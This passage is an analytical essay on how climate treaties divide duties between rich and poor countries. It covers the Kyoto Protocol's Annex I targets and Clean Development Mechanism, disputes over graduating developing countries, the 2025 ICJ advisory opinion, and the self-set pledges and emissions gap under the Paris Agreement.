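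The grounds also differ because a country can become poor again but cannot undo its past emissions. The G77 and China have insisted on the first ground partly for this reason. In Rajamani's account of the talks before 2009, they argued that differentiation came at least partly from historical and moral responsibility, so a developing country did not lose its claim to lighter duties merely by growing richer. But this argument protects some members much better than others. India's share of past emissions is still far below its share of the world's population. China's share of past emissions is now close to its share of the population, and only the United States has emitted more than China.

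The choice of ground also matters for the ladder-kicking charge. A rich country admits step 1 of the charge if it pays because it caused the problem, but not if it pays because it can afford to, and in that case its payment looks more like charity. A government that suspects the motive behind a limit will probably value the admission apart from the money, and the American statement was designed to withhold it.

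Roeben and Amakoromo treat need as a third argument, which neither of these grounds covers. Principle 6 of the declaration addresses need separately, giving priority to the least developed and most environmentally vulnerable countries. The Marshall Islands have a strong claim based on need, whatever India or China may owe.

### Different duties, more time, or help

Lawyers sort the rules that put the principle into practice by what they vary. In Rajamani's classification there are three forms of differential treatment:

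- **Different core duties.** The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, for example, set emission targets for developed countries but not for developing ones.
- **Different terms for carrying out a duty.** A country may get a later deadline, a more convenient base year, or gentler treatment if it fails to comply. Under the UNFCCC, developed countries had to send in their first reports within six months. Developing countries had three years, counted from when they joined or when money became available, and the least developed could choose their own date.
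- **Assistance.** Richer countries provide money or technology so that poorer ones can do what the treaty asks.

Each of these forms answers the effect version of the charge, but each affects the common limit differently. An exemption from the core duty protects growth most directly, but it lets the exempted emissions rise, which is bad for the small islands. Extra time does the same for a while. Assistance can leave the limit intact, but somebody has to keep paying for it. According to Rajamani, governments have fought hardest over exemptions from the core duty.

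All parties to the convention have some duties, such as counting their emissions and drawing up national programmes to limit them. Under Article 4.7, the extent to which developing countries carry out theirs "will depend" on whether developed countries deliver the promised money and technology. The article also recognises that economic development and ending poverty are the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries.

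This is about as direct a reply to the charge as a treaty could give. It assures a government that fears being kept from developing that it need not take a more expensive path unless others help pay for it. But the wording is ambiguous. Treaties usually create duties with the word "shall", so "will depend" can be read as a legal condition or as only a forecast that poor countries without money won't do much. The article also provides no way to decide when the help has been enough. A developed country can say it has paid while a developing country says it has not, and each can then blame the other for its own inaction. If the money falls short, a developing country's remedy is to do less about climate change, which may hurt the country itself.

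### A principle without a rule

Biniaz told the lawyers in 2002 that the principle was neither necessary nor helpful. Negotiators had already given countries different duties, and done it well, before anyone announced a principle. The 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, for instance, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if their use of the harmful chemicals was low enough. Biniaz complained that once the principle existed, delegates cited it instead of working out how long a grace period should be. In talks on funding the United Nations Environment Programme, developing countries argued that the principle exempted them from paying. In other talks, they ignored the word "common" and concluded that they had no commitments.

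Charles Di Leva, a lawyer for the World Bank, replied at the same meeting that such principles develop because states need shared ways of looking at hard problems. Biniaz is right that no one can derive a deadline or a sum of money from the phrase. But a deadline without a stated reason can look like a concession the poor country happened to win, and the ladder-kicking charge is largely about reasons. Having rich countries say why the burden is unequal has some value, even if they then disagree about how unequal it should be.

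The lawyer Thomas Leclerc goes further than Biniaz, arguing in a 2021 essay that the United States also filed with the Court that the principle never had any legal value. Governments accepted it because it was vague, and it became vaguer when the Paris Agreement added a reference to "different national circumstances". Leclerc also doubts that the principle brought China and India into the talks, since developing countries stood to suffer most from warming and had reason enough to come. But that does not explain why they would accept limits on their own emissions.

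The dispute over legal force is partly about who is bound. The UNFCCC, which contains the principle, binds its parties. A rule of customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they accept it as law, would also bind states outside the treaty. Those states may come to include the United States, because President Donald Trump ordered it to leave the UNFCCC in January 2026. Roeben and Amakoromo report that most scholars do not consider the principle customary law, since states use it often but disagree about what it requires. The African Union (2024) asked the International Court of Justice to confirm that the principle had become customary law.

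### What the Court decided in 2025

After a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the Court called the principle a core guide to carrying out the climate treaties. It did not grant the African Union's request. The Court wrote that the principle "does not establish new obligations" but helps to interpret treaties and to determine what customary law requires.

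The Court was much clearer than Article 3.1, however, about the grounds for differentiation. It held that the principle takes account of states' "historical and current contributions" to emissions as well as their present capabilities and circumstances. In *Untangling the Gordian knot*, Rajamani (2026), who was a lawyer for Vanuatu in the case, regards this as a decisive answer to a question that governments had avoided since 1992. The answer is also surprisingly bold, because the treaties' articles contain so little about past emissions.

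The Court was more cautious about the principle's legal consequences. Every state has a duty under customary law to take reasonable care not to cause significant harm to the environment, and the Court held that states with greater means must meet a stricter standard. So the principle can affect what a rich country must do even after that country leaves the UNFCCC. But as Rajamani points out, the Court based the stricter standard on capability and did not explain whether a long history of emissions raises it too. The Court also declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle, because the climate treaties do not contain it and states have not accepted it as a general rule between themselves. A country that breaks its duties may still have to make reparation under the ordinary law of state responsibility, but the Court did not consider whether any particular country had broken them.

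The judges also described a spectrum of states rather than two fixed groups, with the most developed at one end and the least developed at the other. In between are states that have progressed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to do something about it. This description fits China, though the Court did not name it. Judge Xue Hanqin, who is Chinese, objected that this middle group would contain some 110 developing countries and had no basis in the treaties. Her complaint is fair as to the lack of criteria, but Rajamani notes that the treaties never had clear criteria for their own categories either.

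Other judges disagreed about how far the principle should go. Julia Sebutinde thought it should have led to additional obligations for developed countries. Dalveer Bhandari and Sarah Cleveland warned that it was not a "get-out-of-jail card" for other countries. Rajamani doubts the opinion will change much inside the climate talks, because the Paris Agreement leaves each government to decide its own fair contribution. A country can therefore decline to place itself in the middle of the spectrum.

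Advisory opinions are not binding, but they can persuade courts and serve as evidence of what the law is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Court Details Countries’ Climate Obligations*. The Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, reported that several developing countries pressed for the principle when environment ministers met at the United Nations Environment Assembly in December 2025. The ministers' declaration reaffirmed all the Rio principles together but did not mention this one by name.

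## Kyoto: binding targets for a fixed list of rich countries

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the only climate treaty that turned the principle of differentiated responsibilities into binding emission targets. It set targets only for the countries in Annex I, the UNFCCC's list of industrialised countries. Negotiators drew up that list in 1992, and it contained the members of the OECD, which were mostly rich, together with Russia and other formerly communist countries in Europe.

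Kyoto answered step 2 of the ladder-kicking charge, the claim that a new rule would limit everyone, by exempting developing countries from its limits. Those countries therefore did not have to trust anybody's motives or work out whether solar power could replace coal.

The parties decided which countries would have targets before they discussed any numbers. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, they agreed that the existing promise was too weak. Depledge (2000), in *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*, explains that it asked Annex I countries only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The conference's decision, the Berlin Mandate, told negotiators to set numerical limits for Annex I countries and to "not introduce any new commitments" for others. The text, which Morrissey (1996) reprints in *Global Climate Change*, accepts that the developing countries' share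 of emissions "will grow to meet their social and development needs". The main weakness of this exemption was already apparent. People expected the larger industrialising countries to be among the biggest emitters within 15 years, according to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*.

### Targets and penalties

Under UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, the listed countries were to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level, on average, over the years 2008 to 2012. The treaty covers six greenhouse gases and converts them all into carbon dioxide. Its targets for 38 countries and the European Community differ a good deal:

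| Country | Change from 1990 |
|---|---|
| European Community | −8% |
| United States | −7% |
| Canada, Japan | −6% |
| Russia, Ukraine, New Zealand | 0 |
| Norway | +1% |
| Australia | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% |

Governments reached these numbers by bargaining rather than by a formula. The European Community then divided its 8% cut among its members. Germany took on a cut of 21%, while Portugal could emit 27% more. Europe's governments were applying differentiated responsibilities to each other, giving poorer members more room to grow, and few of them found this odd.

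A target worked as an allowance. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had to cut by 8% could emit 5 × 92 = 460 million tonnes over the five years. If it needed more, it could buy unused allowance from another listed country. One clause in the Protocol let countries add emissions from land clearing to their starting point if clearing had been a net source of emissions in 1990. This especially helped Australia, which had cleared a lot of land in 1990 and much less since, so it had made part of the progress towards its target before it signed.

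Each listed country had to submit a yearly inventory of its emissions, which teams of foreign experts reviewed. The parties agreed on penalties in 2001. A country that exceeded its allowance by 10 tonnes would lose 13 tonnes from its allowance for the next period, and could not sell any allowance in the meantime. But under the Protocol, binding penalties required an amendment, which the parties never adopted. The deduction could also work only if there was a next period and the offender took part in it. Any country could leave on a year's notice once it had been a member for three years.

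### Brazil's formula

Brazil had proposed calculating the targets by dividing a total cut among Annex I countries according to how much each had contributed to global warming (UNFCCC, *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate*, 1997). Its example used a total cut of 20% by 2010, a figure the small island states had made popular. By Brazil's calculations, Britain would have had to cut by 66%, Germany by 28%, the United States by 23% and Japan by 9%.

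Brazil estimated each country's emissions since 1840, worked out how much of the gas was still in the air each year, and added up those yearly amounts to get the warming. The last step gave old emissions too much weight. It counted a tonne of gas from 1900 as adding the same warming every year it stayed in the air, and ignored the fact that a warmer planet loses more heat to space. Brazil called the method a first approximation. edie's *climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to c02 increases* reports a later study which found that even a revised version exaggerated the rich countries' part. The emissions data were also crude. Brazil had national figures only from 1950, so it estimated the earlier ones by extending the growth of 1950 to 1973 backwards. Japan grew extremely fast in those years, so the method gave it almost no industry before the war.

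Better data could have fixed all this. Getting the countries facing the largest cuts to agree to them was harder, and Britain was never going to accept a 66% cut based on coal it burned in the Victorian era. UNFCCC's *Scientific and Methodological Aspects of the Proposal by Brazil* (1998) records that the parties sent the method to their scientific advisers. The method never determined any country's target.

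The second half of the proposal was more successful. A country that exceeded its ceiling would pay the equivalent of $10 per tonne of carbon, or about $2.70 per tonne of carbon dioxide, into a "clean development fund". Developing countries could apply for money for projects that reduced emissions, and up to a tenth of the money could help them cope with a warmer climate. Each country's maximum share was proportional to its contribution to warming, because Brazil wanted the money to go where the emissions were. Of every $100 million, China could draw about $32 million, India $9 million and the Marshall Islands $950.

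### How a fine became a market

At Kyoto, negotiators turned the fund into the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Brazil had proposed that rich countries pay when they missed their targets, and paying would not have counted as meeting them. The CDM instead lets a rich country, or one of its companies, pay for a project in a developing country and count the resulting cut towards the rich country's own target.

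The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was very close to the "joint implementation" that the United States had wanted all along. According to Morrissey, the G77 had criticised joint implementation as a trick that let rich countries avoid cutting emissions at home. Yet most developing countries accepted the CDM. Sari and Meyers (1999), in *Clean Development Mechanism*, think its Brazilian origin gave them a sense of ownership. If they are right, support for a future bargain may also depend on who appears to have proposed it. Some critics were not persuaded, and Down To Earth's *Clean...Cheap...Complicated...Corrupt...Co-opted* recalls that Southern observers immediately renamed it the "cheap development mechanism".

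Suppose a company in India builds a wind farm of 50 megawatts. The wind is irregular, so over a year the farm produces about a quarter of what it could at full power:

- electricity: 50 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.25 = 109,500 megawatt-hours
- emissions avoided, if the grid it replaces emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour: about 98,500 tonnes
- credits, at one per tonne: 98,500 a year
- income from credits, at €10 each: about €1 million a year

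If the farm sells its electricity at €50 per megawatt-hour, the credits raise its income by almost a fifth. To get them, the company must show that the emissions cut is *additional*, meaning it would not have happened without the credits. It might submit a forecast that the farm would return 10% a year without credits, when investors want 12%. An auditor checks the forecast, a board set up under the Protocol registers the project, and another auditor later confirms the output. A power company in Spain may then buy the credits and emit 98,500 tonnes more than its limit.

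If the forecast was accurate, the two amounts cancel out. But if the company would have built the farm anyway, the credits don't lower India's emissions, and Spain's are 98,500 tonnes higher than they would have been. Both the seller and the buyer gain from an optimistic claim, and the company that wants the credits pays the auditor.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2021), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested this on Indian wind farms. They looked for farms that received credits despite having better prospects than farms that companies had built without credits. Such farms would very probably have gone ahead anyway, and they received at least 52% of the approved credits. Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016), in *How Additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission, assessed the rules for each type of project. They judged that 85% of the projects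 they covered were unlikely to deliver real, additional cuts of the size claimed, and that only 2% were highly likely to. The second result relies more on judgement, but the two studies used very different methods and both found a serious problem.

The most profitable projects had a different fault. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. Because the Protocol counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a factory could collect 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned, and burning it was cheap. Wara (2007), in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, calculated that these factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, and estimated that buyers would pay €4.7 billion for cuts that cost less than €100 million. Most of these cuts were probably additional, since the factories had no other reason to burn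 the gas. But the credit prices gave companies a reason to build factories for the sake of the waste. The UNFCCC parties addressed credits for new factories in 2005, and new factories never became eligible. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits altogether in 2013.

The money reached developing countries, though mostly the larger ones. China hosted the most projects, followed by India. Brazil was third, with 343 by October 2018, according to *Legacy of the CDM*. Africa had a few per cent of the total. A country with few power stations and factories has few emissions to avoid, so the poorest countries had few credits to sell.

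### Byrd–Hagel and the complaint from the North

In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the United States Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any treaty that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) notes that the Senate called the exemption for developing countries inconsistent with the need for global action and warned that unequal treatment could cause such harm.

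The Byrd-Hagel resolution did not demand equal cuts, so a slower rise in emissions could have counted as China's commitment. Senators who wanted strong climate policies also voted for the resolution. But requiring even a slower rise from China was incompatible with the Berlin Mandate, which the American government had accepted two years earlier. President Bill Clinton's government signed the Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

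His successor, George W. Bush, rejected it in March 2001. In a letter that Rajamani quotes, Bush cited the 95–0 vote and objected that Kyoto "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India. The 80 percent refers to population. According to Brazil's submission to the UNFCCC, the exempt countries produced only 25% of carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, although their share was rising quickly.

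Byrd and Hagel's complaint is almost the ladder-kicking charge in reverse. American politicians feared that developing countries would use their exemption to overtake the United States. The complaint is weak if fairness is judged by emissions per person, as India judges it, because an average American emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1997 and an average Indian less than one. But a steelworks in Ohio competes with a steelworks in China regardless of emissions per person, and if only one of them has to pay for its emissions, the other can undercut it. An exemption that is fair to each country's population can therefore still put some companies at an unfair disadvantage, and Kyoto contained nothing to deal with this.

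The American exit gave Russia a veto. Kyoto could take effect only when its members accounted for 55% of Annex I's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. By the figures in Brazil's submission, the United States had produced 36% and Russia 17%, so the remaining countries accounted for less than 47%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization, and the Protocol came into force in February 2005.

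Canada announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Its emissions were almost a fifth above the 1990 level, and its target was 6% below that level. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that Canada would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on foreign credits, and that a treaty without the United States and China could not work. The second reason was sincere enough, since Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, but the United States and China had also been outside the limits when Canada ratified the treaty in 2002. Canada's exit took effect about two weeks before the end of 2012, and it never faced a penalty.

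Japan and Russia stayed through the first period but, like Canada, refused targets for a second. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* attributes their refusal partly to the absence of the United States and partly to the growing emissions of Brazil, China and India. The EU and a few others accepted new targets for 2013 to 2020. These became legally binding on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

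### What Kyoto did to emissions

Kyoto succeeded on paper. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found from the final accounts that all 36 countries that took part to the end had complied, though nine had emitted more than their allowance and bought units to cover the excess. Together the 36 beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", allowance that Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours did not need because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, before the Protocol existed.

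Compliance is therefore a poor measure of what the Protocol achieved. Measuring its effect requires estimating what the same countries would have emitted without it. In *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, Maamoun (2019) used countries without targets to construct a comparison group that matched the countries with targets before Kyoto. Afterward, emissions were about 7% lower in the countries with targets than in the comparison group. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, Almer and Winkler (2017) applied a similar method to individual large emitters and found very little effect. The disagreement is not surprising, because it is hard to construct a close match for Germany or Japan from countries that had no targets.

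Even a 7% cut does not help the climate if the emissions move abroad. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. The EU now tries to prevent emissions from moving abroad with its carbon border charge. Leakage also happens without any competition between factories, because when Europe burns less oil and coal, their world price falls and other countries burn more.

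*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) looked for leakage in trade data from 40 countries between 1995 and 2007. Governments that expected their emissions to fall may have been readier to accept targets, which would make Kyoto look more effective than it was. To correct for this, the study predicted each country's commitment from whether it had joined the International Criminal Court, assuming that membership reflects a willingness to join treaties and does not affect emissions. It found that Kyoto commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce the total carbon in what the country consumed. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that targets had increased the carbon in imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

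These results seem to prove the senators right, but the data end in 2007, before the targets applied. They also cover the years after China joined the World Trade Organization, when its exports grew enormously for reasons that had little to do with Kyoto. The study is designed to separate the two effects, but it is hard to be sure it does. Economic models give much lower figures. Branger and Quirion (2014) collected 25 modelling studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* and found average leakage of 14%, with most estimates between 5% and 25%. Part of that leakage comes from cheaper fuel and would occur even if no factory moved.

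The exempt countries probably did gain some industry from Kyoto, though far less than opponents feared. Their emissions from other causes mattered much more. A 5% cut in Annex I emissions is a little under a billion tonnes a year, and in the 2000s China's emissions rose by that amount roughly every year and a half.

### A list that stayed the same

Brazil's submission used a scenario in which the yearly emissions of the exempt countries would catch up with those of Annex I in 2037. They actually caught up in the mid-2000s. The table gives rounded figures for 1990 and 2024. The income figures come from the World Bank and are not adjusted for inflation, and the fossil carbon dioxide figures come from the Global Carbon Project.

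| Country | In Annex I? | Income per head (US$) | CO₂ per head (tonnes) | Total CO₂ (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | no | 320 → 13,300 | 2 → 9 | 2,500 → 12,300 |
| South Korea | no | 6,600 → 36,000 | 6 → 11 | 250 → 580 |
| Saudi Arabia | no | 7,000 → 35,000 | 13 → 20 | 210 → 700 |
| Qatar | no | 15,000 → 76,000 | 25 → 40 | 12 → 120 |
| Ukraine | yes | 1,600 → 5,400 | 14 → 4 | 700 → 140 |

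Some of the classifications were strange from the start. Turkey was on the Annex I list because it belonged to the OECD, and also on a second list, Annex II, of countries that had to help pay for developing countries' efforts. Saudi Arabia counted as a developing country. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* points out that Turkey therefore had a duty to support a country with about twice its income per head. Turkey refused to join the convention on these terms. The parties did not remove it from Annex II until 2001, and it stayed in Annex I with recognition of its "special circumstances".

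No large developing country ever joined Annex I. The countries added were Croatia, Cyprus, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and Slovenia, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced Czechoslovakia.

Several governments had tried to provide for graduation, which means moving a country from lighter to heavier duties as it grows richer. Morrissey reports that critics in 1996 already objected to the lack of any route into Annex I, and that the senior American negotiator Timothy Wirth spoke of developing countries' "graduation to compliance". In early 1997 the United States proposed that the parties agree by 2005 on binding targets for everyone, with criteria that would apply automatically. The EU's draft list of countries with targets included Mexico and South Korea, which had just joined the OECD. Both refused, and Mexico argued that OECD membership could not create duties under the climate convention.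 Depledge reports that negotiators also deleted a draft article that would have let developing countries take on targets voluntarily. India and China saw even voluntary targets as dangerous, because once some developing countries had accepted them, the rest would be under pressure to follow.

The legal procedure was also an obstacle. Parties were to amend Annex I by consensus if possible. As a last resort, three quarters of them could amend it by vote, but the change would then bind only those that accepted it. Under the Protocol, nobody could alter the list of targets without "the written consent of the Party concerned". A country would therefore take on a target only if it volunteered. Doing so would bring it heavier duties and no benefit, and once the CDM was running, it would also lose the right to sell credits.

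Suppose, however, that governments had agreed to move countries up by a rule. They would still have had to choose what to measure:

- **Income per head.** A threshold of $20,000 catches South Korea and the Gulf states but misses China, the largest emitter in the world. A threshold low enough for China also catches the Maldives, which has about the same income per head and may disappear under the sea.
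- **Total emissions.** This catches China, but also India, where most people are still poor. It misses Qatar because Qatar is small.
- **Emissions per head.** This catches the Gulf states, South Korea and now China, and spares India. It would also spare Ukraine, which already had duties.

A combination of measures would work better than any single one. Koketso, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities*, reviews several proposals of this kind, including a "multi-stage" approach, in which a country first slows the growth of its emissions, then stabilises them and finally cuts them. The government of a poor country could see in advance what it would have to do and when, and would have no obligations until it could afford to meet them. This seems fairer to almost everyone than Kyoto's list. But each government could calculate where a given formula would place it, so each preferred a different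 formula.

Rajamani describes how countries proposed criteria for differentiating among themselves in 2008, when they were discussing what should follow Kyoto's first period. Australia suggested income per head, Japan added OECD membership and share of world emissions, and Canada listed half a dozen criteria, including population growth. Australia observed that Brazil, China, Iran, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea all had higher incomes per head than Ukraine. The G77 and China responded with a "firm rejection" of any proposal to differentiate among developing countries. They cited historical responsibility and said that such differentiation would mean renegotiating the treaties. Rajamani adds that many of them feared losing the unity that gave them their bargaining power.

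The G77 countries had some reason to be suspicious of the timing. The proposals came from countries that had promised to take the lead, but Canada was far above its target and the United States had rejected its own. However, the G77's position also required Botswana to defend an exemption from binding targets for Singapore, a much richer country.

### Who sheltered behind the principle

The poorest countries gained little from the exemption from binding targets, because a cap would hardly have constrained them. The countries that gained the most had large or fast-growing emissions, and several were rich or rapidly becoming so.

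Besides defending their own exemption, the oil exporters opposed binding targets for rich countries. In 1996 ministers called for legally binding targets, at that stage for Annex I only. Morrissey reports that OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, objected outright, as did Russia. The targets would not apply to OPEC's members, but their customers would buy less oil. The UNFCCC already listed countries that depend on selling fossil fuels among those with special needs, alongside small islands and countries prone to drought. Its parties then wrote into the Protocol that rich countries should strive to minimise the harm their cuts did to such countries, and that the parties would consider "funding, insurance and transfer of technology". Saudi Arabia argued for years that this should include compensation for lost oil sales.

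The argument has some merit. A poor country that depends on oil income, such as Chad or Nigeria, does lose if its customers stop buying, so the effect version of the charge applies to it directly. But Saudi Arabia had already grown rich by selling oil and was asking for help to stay rich.

Rich countries used special circumstances in the same way. Iceland argued that a single new factory could sharply raise the emissions of a very small economy, and asked not to count emissions from large new industrial plants, by which it meant aluminium smelters. According to *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime*, Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu were among the countries that criticised this request in 1998, and the islands warned against granting exemptions before the Protocol was in force. In 2001 Iceland got an exemption for up to 1.6 million tonnes a year,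 although its target already allowed it the largest increase of any country.

The small islands had been the first to propose a treaty with numerical targets, a 20% cut for Annex I by 2005. They considered Kyoto's 5% far too little and, once China had become the largest emitter, considered any treaty that left China out inadequate too. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, Tuvalu asked for talks on a second treaty, alongside the Kyoto Protocol, that would also bind the larger developing countries. Other small islands and several African countries supported the proposal. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed it, and Tuvalu's delegate had the session suspended.

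## Paris: every country sets its own target

By 2009 the United States would not accept a binding target unless China did, and China would not accept one set by other governments. Kyoto's fixed list of countries with binding targets could not meet both conditions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the list and let every government set its own target.

### From Bali to Beijing

The change took eight years, beginning at Bali in December 2007, when governments started talks on an agreement that would include the United States. Their plan referred to "developed" and "developing" countries instead of Annex I, and developing countries agreed to consider "nationally appropriate" steps to limit their own emissions if others supported them with technology and money. The Americans at first rejected the wording, which made the support and the steps equally open to checking. They accepted it after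 Kevin Conrad, a delegate from Papua New Guinea, told them to lead or get out of the way.

Governments had planned to finish the new treaty at Copenhagen in 2009. Instead, on the last night, President Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu, Venezuela and a few others objected that so few countries had negotiated it, so the conference merely "took note" of it. But the accord introduced the method that Paris later adopted, in which each government wrote its own pledge. China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45% between 2005 and 2020, which allowed its total emissions to keep rising.

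At Durban in 2011, governments decided to conclude a new agreement by 2015 that would be "applicable to all Parties". This ended the exemption they had granted developing countries in the Berlin Mandate, and the decision did not mention equity or differentiated responsibilities. India's environment minister, Jayanthi Natarajan, asked whether she was supposed to write a blank cheque and sign away the livelihoods of 1.2 billion Indians. Her objection was a ladder-kicking charge about the agreement's effects. India accepted the decision after delegates softened the wording on the new agreement's legal form.

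In November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. They also stated that the new global climate agreement should reflect common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, "in light of different national circumstances". This wording kept the principle for China and gave the United States a qualifier implying that a country's duties could change as its circumstances did. Governments adopted the phrase a month later at their conference in Lima, and it appears almost unchanged in Article 2.2 of the Paris Agreement.

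### Different rules for different subjects

The Paris Agreement does not refer to Annex I, and it contains no definition of a developed country. How far countries' duties differ depends on the subject:

| Subject | All countries | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Targets (Article 4) | must submit a plan every five years | developed countries "should" lead with absolute cuts |
| Reporting (Article 13) | must report emissions and progress | developing countries that need leeway get it |
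| Money (Article 9) | may contribute | developed countries "shall" provide it |

Each plan is called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and each new one should go further than the last. A government must take steps aimed at achieving its NDC, but missing the target is not in itself a breach. The agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone.

In the final draft of Article 4.4, developed countries "shall" make absolute cuts, meaning reductions in total emissions, such as 30% below the 2005 level. Developing countries may start with looser targets and are "encouraged" to move towards targets for their entire economies. American lawyers noticed the word "shall" on the last afternoon. A legal duty to cut emissions would probably have needed the Senate's consent, which was as unlikely as it had been for Kyoto. John Kerry, the secretary of state, told the French hosts that the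 United States could not join on those terms. An official then read out "should" in a list of small corrections, and the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, quickly declared the agreement adopted. The change, presented as the correction of a typing error, removed rich countries' clearest duty to cut emissions.

Governments replaced the separate reporting systems for rich and poor countries with a single one. Under the detailed rules they agreed at Katowice in 2018, a developing country decides whether it needs leeway. It may then, for example, report three greenhouse gases instead of seven. In return, it must explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will be able to follow the full rule. Reviewers may not dispute its decision. This is a mild form of graduation, and it has caused far less trouble than the proposals to move countries into Annex I, probably because each country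 decides for itself when it is ready.

Article 9 is the closest to the old division. Developed countries have a binding duty to provide money, while others are only encouraged to do so. India's delegation stressed this duty at the start of the 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, according to *India stresses equity in global climate action at COP31* (The New Indian Express, 2026). But the article doesn't set an amount that any country must provide.

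### Promises that depend on money

Many developing countries make a two-part pledge. They promise one cut unconditionally and a larger one if other countries pay for it. In 2021 Pakistan's government forecast that the country would emit about 1,600 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030 if it did nothing. It promised to stay 15% below this forecast with its own resources, and 50% below it if it received foreign grants:

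- with its own resources: 1,600 × 0.85 = 1,360 million tonnes
- with grants as well: 1,600 × 0.50 = 800 million tonnes

Pakistan emitted about 490 million tonnes in 2018, so even the larger promise left room for an increase of more than 60%. The promised cut is measured against the government's own forecast, so a higher forecast would have made the same emissions look like a deeper cut. Sellers of Kyoto's carbon credits had a similar incentive to forecast high emissions.

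Worldwide, only about a quarter of the pledged emissions cut is conditional on outside help. *The new NDCs for 2035*, an analysis by the Dutch government's environmental research agency, PBL, covers the plans that 104 countries had submitted by the end of March 2026. The unconditional pledges would reduce global emissions by 8 to 9% between 2019 and 2035, and the conditional ones would raise this to 11 or 12%. The conditional share is low because the biggest emitters mostly make unconditional pledges, though most of the pledge from a country like Pakistan is conditional.

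Conditional pledges put figures on the UNFCCC's bargain of action in return for help. A conditional NDC shows how much more a country would do with help, and sometimes what that would cost. But no other government has to accept the offer, and, as under the convention, nobody rules on whether the help was enough. At Antalya, the Philippine delegation called a target without means "a promise without a pathway" (Reuters, *COP31 climate talks see no consensus as EU, others reject deal*, 2026).

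### Targets that do not add up

Letting countries set their own targets makes it much harder to argue that rich countries are deliberately using climate agreements to hold poorer ones back. India can hardly accuse the United States of imposing a target that Indian officials wrote. The argument that the targets hold back development, whatever the motive, is also weaker, since a government that finds its target too expensive chose it itself. Countries still face outside pressure, because Europe can charge for carbon at its border and lenders can refuse to finance gas.

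Because each country sets its own target, nothing ensures that the combined cuts are large enough. Each country bears the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it has a reason to promise little and hope that others promise more. Governments rely on publicity and a joint review every five years to counter this. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the plans, taken together, must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but it did not say whose plans were too weak.

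Every year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates the emissions gap, the difference between what countries would emit if they kept their pledges and what a given temperature limit allows. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the main findings of UNEP's newest report. Countries emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Their new plans would cut this by 11 to 15% by 2035, but keeping warming below 2°C would require a cut of about 24%.

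UNEP no longer thinks warming can be held to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. In its most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, which would require cutting emissions by 45% by 2035. Even if countries keep all their conditional pledges, their emissions in 2035 will be 16 billion tonnes too high for this scenario and 6 billion too high for 2°C. The 16-billion-tonne gap exceeds China's current yearly emissions from fossil fuels. It would have been 25 billion tonnes under the 1.5°C scenario UNEP used a year earlier, so the gap looks smaller mainly because UNEP has dropped that scenario.

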